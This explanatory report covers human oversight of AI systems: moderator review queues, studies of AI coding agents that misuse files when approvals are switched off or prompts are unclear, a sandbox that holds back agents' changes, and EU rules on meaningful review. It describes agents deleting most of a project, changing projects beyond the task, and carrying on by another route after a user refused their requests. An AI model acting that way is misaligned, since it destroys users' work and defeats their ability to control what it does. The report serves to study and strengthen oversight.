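The survey also shows why times in a queue log can be misleading. More than 84% of moderators at least sometimes leave the queue to look for context, such as the rest of a conversation or the user's history. One moderator of a book community searches the web to check whether a cover is real. A log might count this work as idle time. Some moderators also skip reports they are unsure about and leave them for a colleague. One said, "Better to wait than to act too fast and regret it." A long wait may therefore mean that a case is difficult, even when the team has time to spare.

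The 74.5% is not an estimate for Reddit as a whole. The researchers invited the moderators of 1,400 communities, which they found through people who post in forums about moderating. Moderators annoyed by the queue also had more reason to reply.

### Approvals switched off and prompts that explain too little

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where developers report software faults. In 158 reports, the agent had caused confirmed harm, such as wiping a drive or overwriting source code. Another 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness with no demonstrated harm.

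Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reported incidents. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often through a setting nicknamed "YOLO mode". In 31, the approval prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision. These add up to 111, so six incidents must belong to both groups.

These failures need different remedies. If approvals are off, a clearer prompt would make no difference because nobody would see it. If the prompt is uninformative, the user sees it but can't tell what they are approving. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code inside the script run. Software logs could easily show which actions ran without a prompt. To find out whether a prompt was clear enough, someone has to read it and compare it with what the command did.

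Users may also turn off later approval requests by accepting a prompt they don't understand. One prompt in the study showed a long line of code for editing a file and offered not to ask again about that type of edit.

When user review failed, something else had often failed too. Zhong and colleagues blamed the AI model in 168 reports and the software that runs it in 218, and many reports had more than one cause. In one report, a user turned off delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

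The reports can't show how risky it is to switch approvals off, because nobody knows how many sessions ran safely that way. Automatic approval contributed to 28% of the reports, but Anthropic's usage data show that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off. The two figures cover different products and periods, so their similarity proves little, but the 28% figure alone is not evidence that automatic approval adds risk.

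Public reports probably also overstate how severe the typical accident is. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm could not be fully reversed. If people are five times as likely to report permanent damage as damage they can repair, a true share of only 12% would produce that figure. Leaks are likely to be missing from the reports, since a user who never learns that an agent leaked a password can't report it.

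Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them, so the user can review what happened to the files instead of guessing what a command will do. In 11 tests with hidden damage, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes, though a tired user might not notice them. The system still has to ask the user before an agent reads a sensitive file, because nobody can undo a leak.

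### Why people approve

Zhong and colleagues attribute automatic approval to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and many of the answers fit that explanation. One interviewee said that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent. Another worried about permissions at first but found that the requests were all similar, and said "after that, I stopped caring". A third said they had three hours to deliver some work, read none of the code and shipped it once it passed a test.

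In the survey, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. More than three-quarters said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges.

People probably overestimate how carefully they read requests. 48% say they read them carefully, but only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers stopped a dangerous command, although the testers were different people and had less at stake.

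Habit and time pressure also make approvals poor training data. Some proposed systems learn from a user's past decisions which actions to allow without asking. Salerno and colleagues warn that someone who clicks "allow" fifty times may only be tired. The system would then permanently allow actions that the user had approved without paying attention.

Asking people to write rules in advance may not help either. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Participants could set standing rules, but they mostly chose to have the agent ask them each time. Their rules blocked less overreach than approving actions one by one or leaving the decisions to an AI model. People had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when asked.

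An agent can also exceed its task without violating its permissions. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another interviewee refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and continued the task another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method respected the refusals. In a log, this would look like a few successful overrides followed by ordinary work. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

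The researchers recruited participants through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong views about agents may be overrepresented. The researchers also relied on participants' own accounts and did not observe them at work.

### Time, information and authority

The developer with a three-hour deadline lacked time, and users who saw uninformative prompts lacked information. Meta's regional reviewers could clear a listed account's post but lacked the authority to remove it. The EU's AI Act addresses some of these problems by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The systems must also allow those people to interpret the output correctly and to disregard or reverse it.

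EU data protection guidance from 2018 sets a similar test for whether a person is really involved in a decision. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the system's output without influencing the result does not count as involved. Neither text sets a minimum time for each case, although a reviewer with a few seconds can hardly consider all the relevant data.

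An organisation could check part of this from its queue and override records.

| Condition | What records can show | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Cases per reviewer, minutes per case and the backlog at the time | Whether the reviewer used the time to examine the case |
| Information | Which documents the reviewer had and opened | Whether they understood them, and what they looked up elsewhere |
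| Authority | Whether overrides took effect, and how often a manager reversed them | Whether reviewers avoided overrides because they feared the consequences |

Records are most useful for exposing clear failures. A reviewer who decided 200 cases in an hour had an average of 18 seconds for each, whatever the written procedure required. At Meta, records would have shown that regional reviewers found violations in posts that then stayed up for days. But a reviewer with enough time, the right documents and the power to override the AI may still approve everything out of habit. Planting cases with known errors would reveal this, and confidential interviews could help explain it.
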